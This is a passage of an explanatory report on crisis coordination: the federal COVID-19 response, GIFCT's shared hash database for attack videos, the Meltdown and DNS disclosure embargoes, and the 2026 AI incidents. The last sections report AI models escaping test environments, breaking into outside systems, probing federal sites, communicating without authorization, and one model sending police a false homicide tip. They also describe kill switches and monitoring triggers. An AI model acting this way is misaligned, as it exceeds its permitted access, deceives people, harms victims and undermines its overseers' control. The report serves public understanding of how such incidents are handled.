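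Pence said FEMA would lead after the handover, but Bloomberg Law reported that FEMA described itself as coordinating "on behalf of" HHS and the White House. HHS moved eight task forces into FEMA's national coordination center, but they did not fit the center's existing structure, which followed NIMS. The two sets of teams worked in parallel, much as federal agencies had after Katrina.

HHS had been named the lead department, but there was confusion inside it too. Government Executive (2021) summarized a 13-month GAO investigation into the flights that brought Americans home in early 2020. HHS divisions had not known which of them should run the operation, and a year later they still disagreed about who had led it. GAO found that the poor coordination had put evacuees, federal staff and the public at risk.

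FEMA (2021), the agency's review of its work through September 2020, does not cover other agencies' actions. FEMA concluded that existing plans had not anticipated that it would lead a pandemic response, and that this had made coordination harder. California's emergency director praised FEMA's regional staff for their responsiveness but noted how late the agency had taken over. Congress never created an independent commission like the one on the September 11 attacks, so the evidence is spread across reviews with limited scopes.

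### The test

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed the federal test in January. On February 4, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it, and the CDC began sending kits to public health laboratories. Within days, many laboratories got positive signals from samples that contained no virus. In 2021, CDC scientists traced the problem to synthetic viral material that had contaminated one component and to the design of another, which let its ingredients react with each other.

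The kit looked for three stretches of the virus's genetic code, although two were enough for a reliable result. Most of the laboratories had trouble with the third. On February 26, more than two weeks after the first complaints, the FDA let them leave it out.

The rules made it difficult for other laboratories to fill the gap. Hospital and university laboratories could normally use tests they had developed themselves without asking the FDA, but once the emergency began, the FDA required them to get an authorization first. Researchers in Seattle tested some swabs they had collected for an influenza study for the new virus anyway. In late February, they found it in a teenager who had not traveled abroad, and officials told them to stop. On February 29, the FDA changed its policy so that qualified laboratories could start testing and apply afterward. The CDC had also limited testing mainly to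 travelers from China and people who had been near a known case, which made local spread hard to detect.

On March 2, the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, predicted that laboratories could perform close to a million tests by the end of the week. On March 6, *The Atlantic* could confirm only 1,895 people tested nationwide. South Korea, which found its first case on the same day as the United States, had tested about 140,000. That is roughly 2,700 people per million in South Korea and 6 in the United States, although the American count was incomplete. Large commercial laboratories then began testing, and by the last week of March the country was reporting about 100,000 results a day. The daily number stalled at around 150,000 for much of April.

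Azar chaired the task force and ran HHS, which gave him authority over both the CDC and the FDA, so the lack of a White House coordinator does not easily explain the delay. Unity of command existed in this case but did not help much, perhaps partly because the FDA's commissioner was not on the task force during its first month. HHS did not name one official to coordinate testing until March 12.

After the rules changed, supplies became the main obstacle to testing. In September 2020, GAO reported shortages of swabs, chemicals, tubes and pipettes, which delayed test results and therefore the isolation of infected people. One of the main swab manufacturers was in northern Italy, which was having its own outbreak.

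GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025) draws on a roundtable of 19 experts, who made nearly 100 suggestions for improvement, including a national testing strategy with clear roles. These reforms may be sensible, but a roundtable cannot show how many infections they would have prevented.

### Masks and gowns

The stockpile was short of masks well before the pandemic response began. The government had distributed about 85 million N95s during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and neither Democratic nor Republican administrations replaced most of them.

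On March 16, Trump told governors to try to get equipment themselves. Governor Charlie Baker of Massachusetts soon complained to him that the state had lost three large orders to the federal government. In early April, the New England Patriots' team plane brought more than a million masks from China to Boston. Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York compared the market to bidding on eBay against 49 other states and then FEMA. He said New York was paying $7 for masks that used to cost 85 cents.

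Suppose ten states each need a million masks in a week when suppliers have three million. Every governor has good reason to bid high, but higher bids cannot produce more masks that week. A single national buyer would still be seven million masks short, though it would probably pay less and could send the three million to the hospitals with the most patients, much as California's fire chiefs divide engines among several fires. High prices also attracted new suppliers in 2020, but manufacturers needed months to add machines for the filter material.

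By May 31, 2020, FEMA had committed about $1.6 billion to contracts, 86 percent of it for goods such as gowns and N95s, according to GAO. Through Project Air Bridge, it also paid to fly supplies in from abroad for private distributors. But states had trouble tracking what they had requested from the federal government, as they had during the Crimson Contagion exercise. That summer FEMA began to pass supply work back to HHS, and GAO urged the two agencies to write down who was responsible for what. GAO also asked for a plan to reduce shortages. HHS still had not produced one in January 2022, according to *HHS falling short in handling public health crises, GAO says* in Becker's Hospital Review.

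### What a coordinator could have changed

A standing coordinator could probably have prevented the confusion over the repatriation flights and brought FEMA in weeks earlier. The coordinator might also have noticed that the FDA's rules were keeping capable laboratories idle while the CDC's test kits did not work. The kits failed because of a laboratory error, and a coordinator could at most have arranged a backup in advance.

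The competition for masks resulted partly from policy. In *Coordinating the Federal Response*, the administration described its approach as "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported". American disaster response normally works this way. It assumes that unaffected states can help affected ones, but in March 2020 every state wanted the same goods. A coordinator could have proposed national purchasing, but the president would have had to approve it. Refilling the stockpile would have required many years of funding from Congress.

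The timing of restrictions also depended mainly on elected leaders. The *New York Times* reported that by the third week of February, the administration's leading health experts had agreed to recommend social distancing. On February 25, Nancy Messonnier of the CDC warned that daily life might face severe disruption. The warning angered Trump, who put Pence in charge the next day. Trump did not announce national distancing guidelines until March 16. He told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had wanted to play the virus down.

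In May 2020, Columbia University researchers modeled how the virus spread between counties and estimated that imposing the same restrictions a week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 of the deaths recorded by May 3, or more than half. The estimate assumes that people would have obeyed earlier orders as well as they obeyed the real ones, and governors could have acted before the president did. Still, it suggests that the delay caused far more deaths than confusion over supply requests did. The causes are hard to separate completely, because better testing in February would have made it harder to deny that the virus was spreading.

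### The office Congress required

In January 2022, GAO added HHS's leadership of health emergencies to its High-Risk List, citing "persistent deficiencies" (CIDRAP, *GAO to HHS*). GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that HHS had still not defined clear roles or rehearsed them. HHS also lacked a network for tracking outbreaks in near real time, which the law had required since 2006.

Congress meanwhile tried to fix the problem with the PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022, which required a permanent Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House. The Biden administration opened it in July 2023, and Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired major general, became its first director on August 7, according to AABB (2023), an association of blood banks.

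The director's main function under the law is to advise the president and to "support strategic coordination" across the government, in the words of the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*. The country now had a coordinator, but the director's influence depended on the president's backing. The law did not solve the problem HHS had identified in 2019, that the lead department could not assign work to others or pay for it.

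A former leader of the office, writing in Think Global Health, credits it with leading the domestic responses to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu, and mapping the government's investments in drugs, vaccines and tests. The bird flu response showed the limits of its influence. The Department of Agriculture found the virus in dairy cattle in March 2024 but did not order nationwide milk testing until December. A coordinator can bring agencies together to discuss such a delay but may lack the power to end it.

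Estimates of the office's peak size range from 15 people to more than 20. Six remained when Trump returned in January 2025. Brenda Goodman of CNN reported early that year that only one would soon be left, and that it was unclear who supervised that person. By the end of June, the office was empty.

Sources disagree about whether Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, ever led the office. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* describes Parker as its head, but its former leader, who is probably the better source, says Parker held a separate post at the National Security Council. Parker resigned in July 2025, which left both offices without a head.

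In July 2026, with measles spreading in the United States and a large Ebola outbreak in Congo, the administration put Sara Brenner, an HHS official on loan, in charge of the pandemic office, where she had no staff. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the National Security Council. Former officials called both women capable but said two people could not do the work. The White House replied that three of its policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together.

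On November 30, Brenner also became acting head of the FDA. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) mentions no successor at the pandemic office.

### Keeping a crisis body alive

Presidents of both parties have let this kind of office lapse. The Clinton White House created a health security post in 1998. George W. Bush's staff dropped it in 2001, then restored the function after that fall's anthrax attacks. Obama's staff folded it into other offices in 2009 and built a new directorate after Ebola. Trump's staff merged that directorate with others in 2018, and Biden's staff restored it in 2021. Presidents tend to create these offices after a frightening outbreak, and later presidents tend to close them if they did not experience the outbreak or if they associate the office with a predecessor.

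Congress wrote the pandemic office into law partly to break this cycle, but the law could not make a president staff it. In May 2026, the provision was still in the U.S. Code, though nobody had worked in the office for almost a year.

The pandemic office's staff were coordinating the bird flu response when the administration changed, but this regular work did not protect the office either. That complicates the lesson from California, where frequent fires kept the command system in use. Fire departments employ their own people, and neighboring chiefs quickly notice if a department stops taking part. The pandemic office served only the president, and most of its staff left with the administration that had assembled them. Britain's crisis secretariat is less exposed to a change of government because permanent civil servants run it whichever party is in power.

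A permanent staff does not guarantee a good response. HHS has had a preparedness office since 2006, but GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) found that the department's emergency preparedness programs still needed better coordination. In 2024, HHS awarded almost $900 million to states and other jurisdictions to help them prepare.

In 2026, the White House defended its handling of the pandemic office much as Morrison had defended the merger in 2020, by saying that others were doing the work. That was a reasonable defense of the merger, because the specialists stayed and later gave a warning. It was much weaker for the pandemic office, because by late July 2025 both that office and the council's biosecurity directorate had no staff. Merging an office but keeping its experienced people can preserve far more of its knowledge than keeping its legal mandate without them.

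The pandemic office had also written a new playbook, which its last staff gave to the National Security Council when they left in 2025. A former official told NOTUS in 2026 that the administration had probably taken the playbook out again, but the official did not know whether anyone was following it.

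## Crisis protocols among competing technology firms

In 2020, President Trump could have ordered HHS and FEMA to work together, but nobody can give such an order to rival technology companies with different owners. They still cooperate in some emergencies. Social media companies jointly block copies of videos that attackers film of themselves. Makers of chips and software keep a newly found flaw secret under an embargo until they can all release fixes.

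### Christchurch and the first 24 hours

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people in attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the shooting on Facebook Live. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, and none of them reported it. Facebook vice president Rosen (2019) writes in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, and that the video had about 4,000 views before the company removed it.

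By then a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on another site. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others that had got through. Users attempted some 1.5 million uploads in total, or 17 a second, and at least one in five succeeded.

Many copies got through because they no longer looked like the original. Some people edited the video to get past Facebook's software, while others filmed a television or recorded their own screens. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It could block them only on its own services, and anyone it turned away could try another company's site.

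Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on a Christchurch mosque in 2019, its members wrote the Content Incident Protocol to coordinate their response to the next such video, and GIFCT became an independent organization.

### How companies block a video without exchanging it

The protocol relies on hashes, which are short numbers that software computes from a file. PDQ, a method Facebook published in 2019, turns an image into 256 ones and zeros that record its broad pattern of light and dark. Nobody can readily rebuild the image from those digits. Two unrelated images differ in about half of the digits, and companies commonly treat two images as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer.

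Suppose reviewers at one company find an attacker's video and add the hashes of its frames to GIFCT's shared database. An hour later, someone uploads a slightly blurred copy to a competitor's site. The competitor's software hashes the copy's frames and sends the upload to a reviewer because the new hashes differ from the stored ones by only nine digits. The companies have exchanged neither the video nor any data about their users. A copy that someone filmed from a television at an angle might differ by 80 digits and get through until a member finds it and adds its hashes. Allowing a larger difference would catch more of these copies but also flag more innocent images.

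A match does not trigger automatic removal. Each company decides what to do under its own rules, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), so companies that disagree about what to allow can still use the same database.

### Who declares the start and the end

GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* requires four conditions for activation. There must be a terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event, and the attacker or an accomplice must have streamed or recorded it. The video must show murder or attempted murder. It must also be spreading on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it will inevitably reach them. These triggers are much more specific than the thresholds for Britain's COBR, although the last one leaves room for judgment.

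GIFCT's Operating Board decides whether to activate the protocol, and no single company can do so alone. GIFCT then alerts its members and the government of the affected country. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, the 2026 board consists of the remaining founders (Meta, Microsoft and YouTube) plus Discord and Twitch, which the other members elected for the year. An activation ends when members report that the volume of uploads has clearly fallen, but they can keep adding hashes afterward.

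GIFCT first tested the protocol in September 2019, at Europol's headquarters in The Hague, with police and government officials taking part. On October 9, a gunman in Halle, Germany, streamed an attack that began at a synagogue, and the board activated the protocol for the first time.

GIFCT retired the protocol in 2025 after nine activations. GIFCT (2025) introduced the Perpetrator Content Incident, which serves much the same purpose. It also added a Digital Footprint Incident, for attackers who were active online but did not film the attack, and an Incident Advisory, for events that are still unclear. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 28 activations in 2026 through November 10, twice as many as in all of 2025. Ten were Perpetrator Content Incidents. GIFCT's staff and members therefore get regular practice, as California's fire agencies do.

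### What activations have achieved

The following figures come from GIFCT's notices about the attacks in Buffalo (*Incident Response*, 2022), Memphis (GIFCT, 2022) and San Diego (GIFCT, 2026).

| | Buffalo, New York | Memphis, Tennessee | San Diego, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | May 14, 2022 | September 7, 2022 | May 18, 2026 |
| Activation (Eastern time) | 4:52 p.m. that day | 9:06 p.m. that day | 11:18 a.m. the next day |
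| Length of activation | 26 hours | 18 hours | 46 hours |
| Visually distinct images and videos that members added | About 870 | About 50 | About 110 |

The number of items is a weak measure of success. GIFCT acknowledges that it does not measure how many people saw the footage or how often anyone uploaded it. A high number could mean that members searched well, or that many people were making new versions.

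The Buffalo attack showed the limits of the system. The gunman killed ten people at a supermarket and streamed the attack on Twitch, where at most 28 people watched before Twitch cut him off, less than two minutes after the violence began. GIFCT activated the protocol about two hours after the attack, but millions of people eventually saw the footage. *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a study by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, found that people had posted links on large platforms to copies on smaller sites, which tended not to be GIFCT members. The database could not yet handle links or PDF files such as the gunman's manifesto. Five days after the attack, Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative that also alerts sites outside GIFCT, had found 105 copies of the video and manifesto on 26 platforms.

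Ofcom noted that GIFCT had activated the same protocol for Buffalo and Memphis, yet the Buffalo video had spread much further. It concluded that a small group of committed supporters had greatly affected how far the videos spread, and that the companies' response had made very little difference. The experts it interviewed disagreed to some extent, and some credited the database and the protocol with greatly reducing the spread of such footage on members' platforms since Christchurch.

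That conclusion seems too strong. The supporters may determine how many people try to upload a video, while the hashes still reduce how many succeed. Measuring the protocol's effect would require knowing how far each video would have spread without it, and two very different attacks cannot show that.

### Secrecy, mistakes and absent companies

Civil liberties groups have objected to the database for years. CDT (2020), a digital rights organization, published a letter from a coalition of them to GIFCT's director. The coalition worried that governments on GIFCT's advisory committee could bypass the courts and push companies to remove lawful speech. It also complained that the database kept growing and that the public knew too little about it.

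EFF, another digital rights group, warns that one company's mistake can spread to many others through the shared database. It cites the Syrian Archive, which collects evidence of war crimes and estimated that YouTube was removing about 13 percent of videos documenting abuses in Syria, rising to 20 percent early in the pandemic. Those were YouTube's own removals, and EFF does not document any that spread to other companies. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, something similar happened with another blocklist in 2008, when a British watchdog added a Scorpions album cover to its list of child abuse images and internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia page.

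GIFCT's main safeguard is that each company decides for itself how to handle a match. Members can also comment on one another's hashes, but at the end of 2025 only about 2 percent of the 2.4 million hashes had any comments. Most of those comments agreed with the original label, but that is little evidence that the other 98 percent are labeled correctly. Checking the rest would be difficult because companies eventually delete the original files, in line with privacy law, and nobody can tell from a hash what the file depicted.

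The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarizes a discussion in which participants wanted independent oversight and a way for users to challenge removals. One participant thought giving up tools such as hash databases would probably endanger human rights more than using them. That is easier to accept for a video of a murder than for the "glorification of terrorist acts", the database's most common label for a type of behavior.

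GIFCT is also missing important companies. TikTok was not a member at the time of the Buffalo attack, but it joined in 2025, as did Anthropic. X, a founding member as Twitter, left the same year. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, but it lists only 23 companies and services that had connected to the hash database or were connecting to it, and TikTok and Anthropic are not on that list.

GIFCT can alert its members but cannot make them remove anything. Governments can legally require removal. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, for example, can give a service 24 hours to take down seriously harmful content, and it sent removal notices for the Buffalo video to sites around the world.

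### Meltdown and Spectre

A public warning about a flaw in a widely used product can do harm by showing criminals where to look. Companies therefore often agree to an embargo on disclosing such flaws. One of the largest embargoes covered Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in a technique processors use to save time.

A modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of fast memory. Suppose one byte of a password has the value 83. A malicious program cannot read that byte directly, but it can make the processor use the byte during a wrong prediction to choose which of 256 memory locations to load. The program then times how long each location takes to load. Location 83 loads fastest because it is already in the cache, which reveals the byte, and the program can repeat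 the process for the next one.

Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's protected memory, mostly on Intel chips. Spectre tricked other programs into leaking their own data. It affected chips from Intel, AMD and ARM's licensees, and therefore nearly every computer and phone.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in any company's products, reported the problem to Intel, AMD and ARM in June 2017. The team gave the companies 90 days to fix it, according to MacRumors (2018). But operating systems, browsers and cloud services also needed changes, and Google extended the deadline, eventually to January 9, 2018.

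Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers joined the embargo. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Intel had also told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Many smaller cloud companies knew nothing, and neither did the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security. After the news broke, TechCrunch reported that some smaller cloud companies, including Scaleway and Packet, had set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do. Quarantelli would have called these companies an emergent group.

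The US government was not included in the embargo either. According to The Gazette, Intel did not tell US-CERT, the federal team that warned the country about security problems, until January 3, after press reports had begun to circulate. Government Technology's *Intel Confirms Security Flaws Were Kept Quiet for Security Purposes* quotes a letter to Congress in which Intel said it had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

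Companies can reasonably argue for keeping governments out, because intelligence agencies also use such flaws for spying and a company that sells worldwide cannot easily tell only one government. This argument is weaker for Intel, which had already told large companies in China. The secrecy also left public responders unprepared. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University, first advised people to replace their processors, but soon changed its advice to installing updates.

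### Why the secret came out

The secret came out mainly through the repair, because Linux developers do much of their work in public. In late 2017, anyone could see them rushing through a major change that would slow computers down. On December 26, an AMD engineer asked them to exempt AMD's chips and explained which kind of early memory access those chips did not allow. The explanation gave outsiders a strong hint about what was wrong with other chips.

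The Register, a technology news site, reported on January 2 that Intel's chips had a serious design flaw. Other researchers were already trying to reproduce the attack, and the companies disclosed everything on January 3, six days early.

Some of the first repairs caused new problems. Microsoft suspended updates for certain AMD computers after the updates left them unable to start, and Intel told customers to stop installing one set of its updates because machines kept restarting. The companies had seven months to prepare, so the six lost days can explain only part of these problems.

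Representative Greg Walden, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked seven companies why they had imposed the embargo, when they had told the government, and whether they had considered the effects on everyone else. Later in 2018, Walden and Senator John Thune asked CERT/CC how to improve the process. They wrote that late notice is especially risky for companies that must test a repair extensively before installing it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*. Congress did not later require companies to tell the government about such flaws.

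### The DNS repair of 2008

An earlier embargo had gone better. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. A DNS server that requested an address would accept the first reply with the right transaction number, and there were only 65,536 possible numbers. An attacker could query the server for one made-up name after another at a bank's domain, flooding it with forged replies until one matched, and then send the bank's customers to a fake site.

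On March 31, Kaminsky and other experts met at Microsoft's headquarters and agreed on a plan. On July 8, the major makers of DNS software released their repairs together, with help from CERT/CC. The repaired software sent each request through a randomly chosen port, or numbered channel, so a forger had to guess the port as well. With about 64,000 ports available, there were roughly four billion possible combinations.

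Kaminsky asked other researchers not to discuss the details for another month, to give internet providers time to install the patches. The details stayed secret for 13 days, until a security company accidentally published an explanation. Most importantly, though, the embargo had held until the patches were ready.

Better coordination was only one reason. Far fewer companies had to change their products, and random ports were already a known precaution, so the repair revealed little about the flaw, while the repair for Meltdown was much harder to disguise. Still, CERT/CC's role suggests that a public body can take part in an embargo without compromising it.

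### The embargo guidelines and their limits

Each organization inside an embargo can help with the repair but can also leak the secret. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking, ten organizations have about a 90 percent chance (0.99¹⁰) of keeping the secret, and 100 have about a 37 percent chance. Intel had some reason to keep the group small, even though this left other companies exposed.

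The international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) publishes guidelines for embargoes that involve many companies. It advises companies to learn beforehand who depends on their products, build relationships with those organizations, and use a neutral coordinator when a case is too complex to handle alone. It also advises them to prepare a response in case the information leaks early. The Meltdown embargo followed some of this advice, but important users of the chips were still told too late.

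The guidelines are voluntary, so the strongest pressure usually comes from whoever found the flaw. Google did not need the chipmakers' permission to publish, and its deadline gave them a reason to keep working. Governments have begun to add legal duties. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting it. By Intel's account, this requirement would not have applied to Meltdown, because nobody was known to be exploiting it.

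### Competition law

Cooperation between rivals can also break competition law. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. But exchanging hashes or details of a cyberattack rarely affects prices or output. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and a 2015 law gave companies an explicit exemption for it. That exemption lapsed for six weeks in the fall of 2025 before Congress revived it.

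The exemption covers information about cyber threats and defenses against them. It would probably cover information about a method for stealing an AI model, but might not cover a warning that a model can help someone design a pathogen. An agreement to delay or withdraw a model is legally riskier, because it reduces what customers can buy. The companies could say they were protecting the public, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an association of engineers, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe.

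None of this makes a joint emergency response illegal. But lawyers would need to settle in advance what the companies may tell one another and agree to do, because the lawyers are unlikely to manage it in the first hour of an emergency.

### What AI developers have agreed

The leading AI developers have taken a first step through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry group founded in 2023. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, all its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the sharing is voluntary and that the Forum spent a year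 defining its scope with the firms' experts and lawyers.

Members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. Outsiders cannot easily judge how useful these exchanges were.

Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told Congress that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list leaves out xAI and the Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download and run.

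Sharing information is also different from responding together. In its slides, the Frontier Model Forum separates the two and assigns containment and recovery to internal teams and affected parties. Suppose one member discovers a jailbreak that works on every company's models. It can warn the other five, and each can test and repair its own models. If a competitor's model is already attacking hospital computers, the member can phone the competitor and ask it to shut the model down, but the agreement does not oblige the competitor to do so. The agreement also has no known equivalent of GIFCT's triggers or of the board that declares an activation. The question of how to respond together is no longer hypothetical, because several members' models got out of test environments in 2026.

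Most of developers' binding duties are to report to governments. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Neither rule lets one company summon the others. Further warnings are voluntary and may be informal, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes in a brief. It calls for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information.

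Anthropic tried something closer to an embargo in April 2026, when it withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave early access to selected organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Some of these partners compete with Anthropic in AI.

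Early access gives defenders a head start, but Anthropic chose who received it, much as Intel decided which customers to tell about Meltdown. Organizations outside the program had to wait for their suppliers to release patches. Anthropic also could not control how long the head start would last, because a competitor could release an equally capable model at any time. Companies could give defenders more time by agreeing to hold such models back, but that kind of agreement is the most likely to raise problems under competition law.

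## The AI incidents of 2026 and who responded

By the summer of 2026, the leading AI developers had agreed to share warnings with one another but had no agreement to respond to an emergency together. On July 21, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted five days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

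Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic says the disclosure prompted the search.

### From the event to the announcement

The table covers three cases and draws on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

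| | Claude break-ins | OpenAI agents on federal websites | False tip to Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | From April | Summer | July 18 |
| Detection | July 24 | By September 25 | Within about two months |
| Notice to those affected | July 27 | By September 26 | After about two months |
| Notice to government | None mentioned in the July report | The agencies were the ones affected | The police were the ones affected |
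| Publication | July 30 | September 25 | October 9 |

Once Anthropic started looking, it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search and published its findings a week later. But the earliest break-in had happened about three months before, and Anthropic, the only party that could have started a response, had not noticed it. The two victims it managed to reach by July 30 had not detected anything either.

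The July search also missed a case. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 test records to 481 million and found nothing else as serious. An outsider would have needed Anthropic's cooperation to make that search, much as the governor of Pennsylvania depended on the utility to tell him about the reactor.

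It is unclear whether or when Anthropic told any government about the first three cases before it told the public. Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, complained on September 2 that the company had not fully answered his questions about when its staff must escalate an incident or report it to the government. California's new reporting law probably did not apply, because it generally treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed.

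Casar's letter also mentions an earlier warning at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's August 26 report, one of its teams saw models communicating without authorization in late May, but nobody escalated it. The team had this information weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but no rule required anyone to decide what to do about it.

The police case caused no known harm. During an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a form on a Philadelphia police website. Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the site filtered the tip out as spam before detectives saw it. The police still had good reason to call the two-month delay "unacceptable", because a more convincing tip could have misled an investigation for that whole time. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its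 internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

OpenAI warned the federal agencies whose websites its agents had used in unexpected ways. The Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had not obtained any nonpublic information. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this.

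Governments can cause these incidents as well as suffer them. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a report from the Chinese newswire 华尔街见闻. That was a lot for one company to handle while also investigating itself. Most of the organizations probably knew only about the activity that affected them.

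### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes a two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

OpenAI also adopted an activation trigger. When its monitoring software finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the software alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Doubt about an alarm therefore leads to a pause, unlike at Three Mile Island, where the people in charge doubted alarming thermometer readings and carried on. The rule is still fairly slow for software. OpenAI allows up to another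 30 minutes for the alert itself, so an agent could keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble.

On September 20, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it stopped that run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon dates the wider pause to September 25, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed the incidents on federal websites. OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. Those dates seem to count from the first stopped run. If so, some other work with these models may have continued for about five days.

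TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed in the September incident. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order from a person or monitoring system, not counting the time needed to notice the problem. It was also training its most advanced models without live internet access and had introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

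OpenAI decided by itself when to pause and when to resume. No government body had ordered the pause, and President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on October 23, when KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported it. The day before, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Their findings are a good argument for having outsiders check the repairs before a restart, though they do not prove that OpenAI restarted too soon, since testers find flaws in most large computer systems.

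OpenAI also set itself deadlines for disclosing misbehavior by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, typically those involving other organizations, may take longer. The extra time is sensible, since a victim may need to repair its systems before anyone describes the weakness, but it means the loosest deadline applies to the incidents that most need coordination. Kai Chen, an OpenAI research lead, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard.

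### The federal practices of October 2026

Federal officials were working on how to handle AI incidents before the Hugging Face break-in. The administration's AI Action Plan had directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to bring AI into existing incident response. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented by two NIST employees at a workshop in May, divided AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of AI. Raunak and Cihon were still asking whether the existing guidance for cyberattacks was enough.

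On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, and CISA helps civilian agencies and private operators defend their own networks.

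| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organization |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analyzing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
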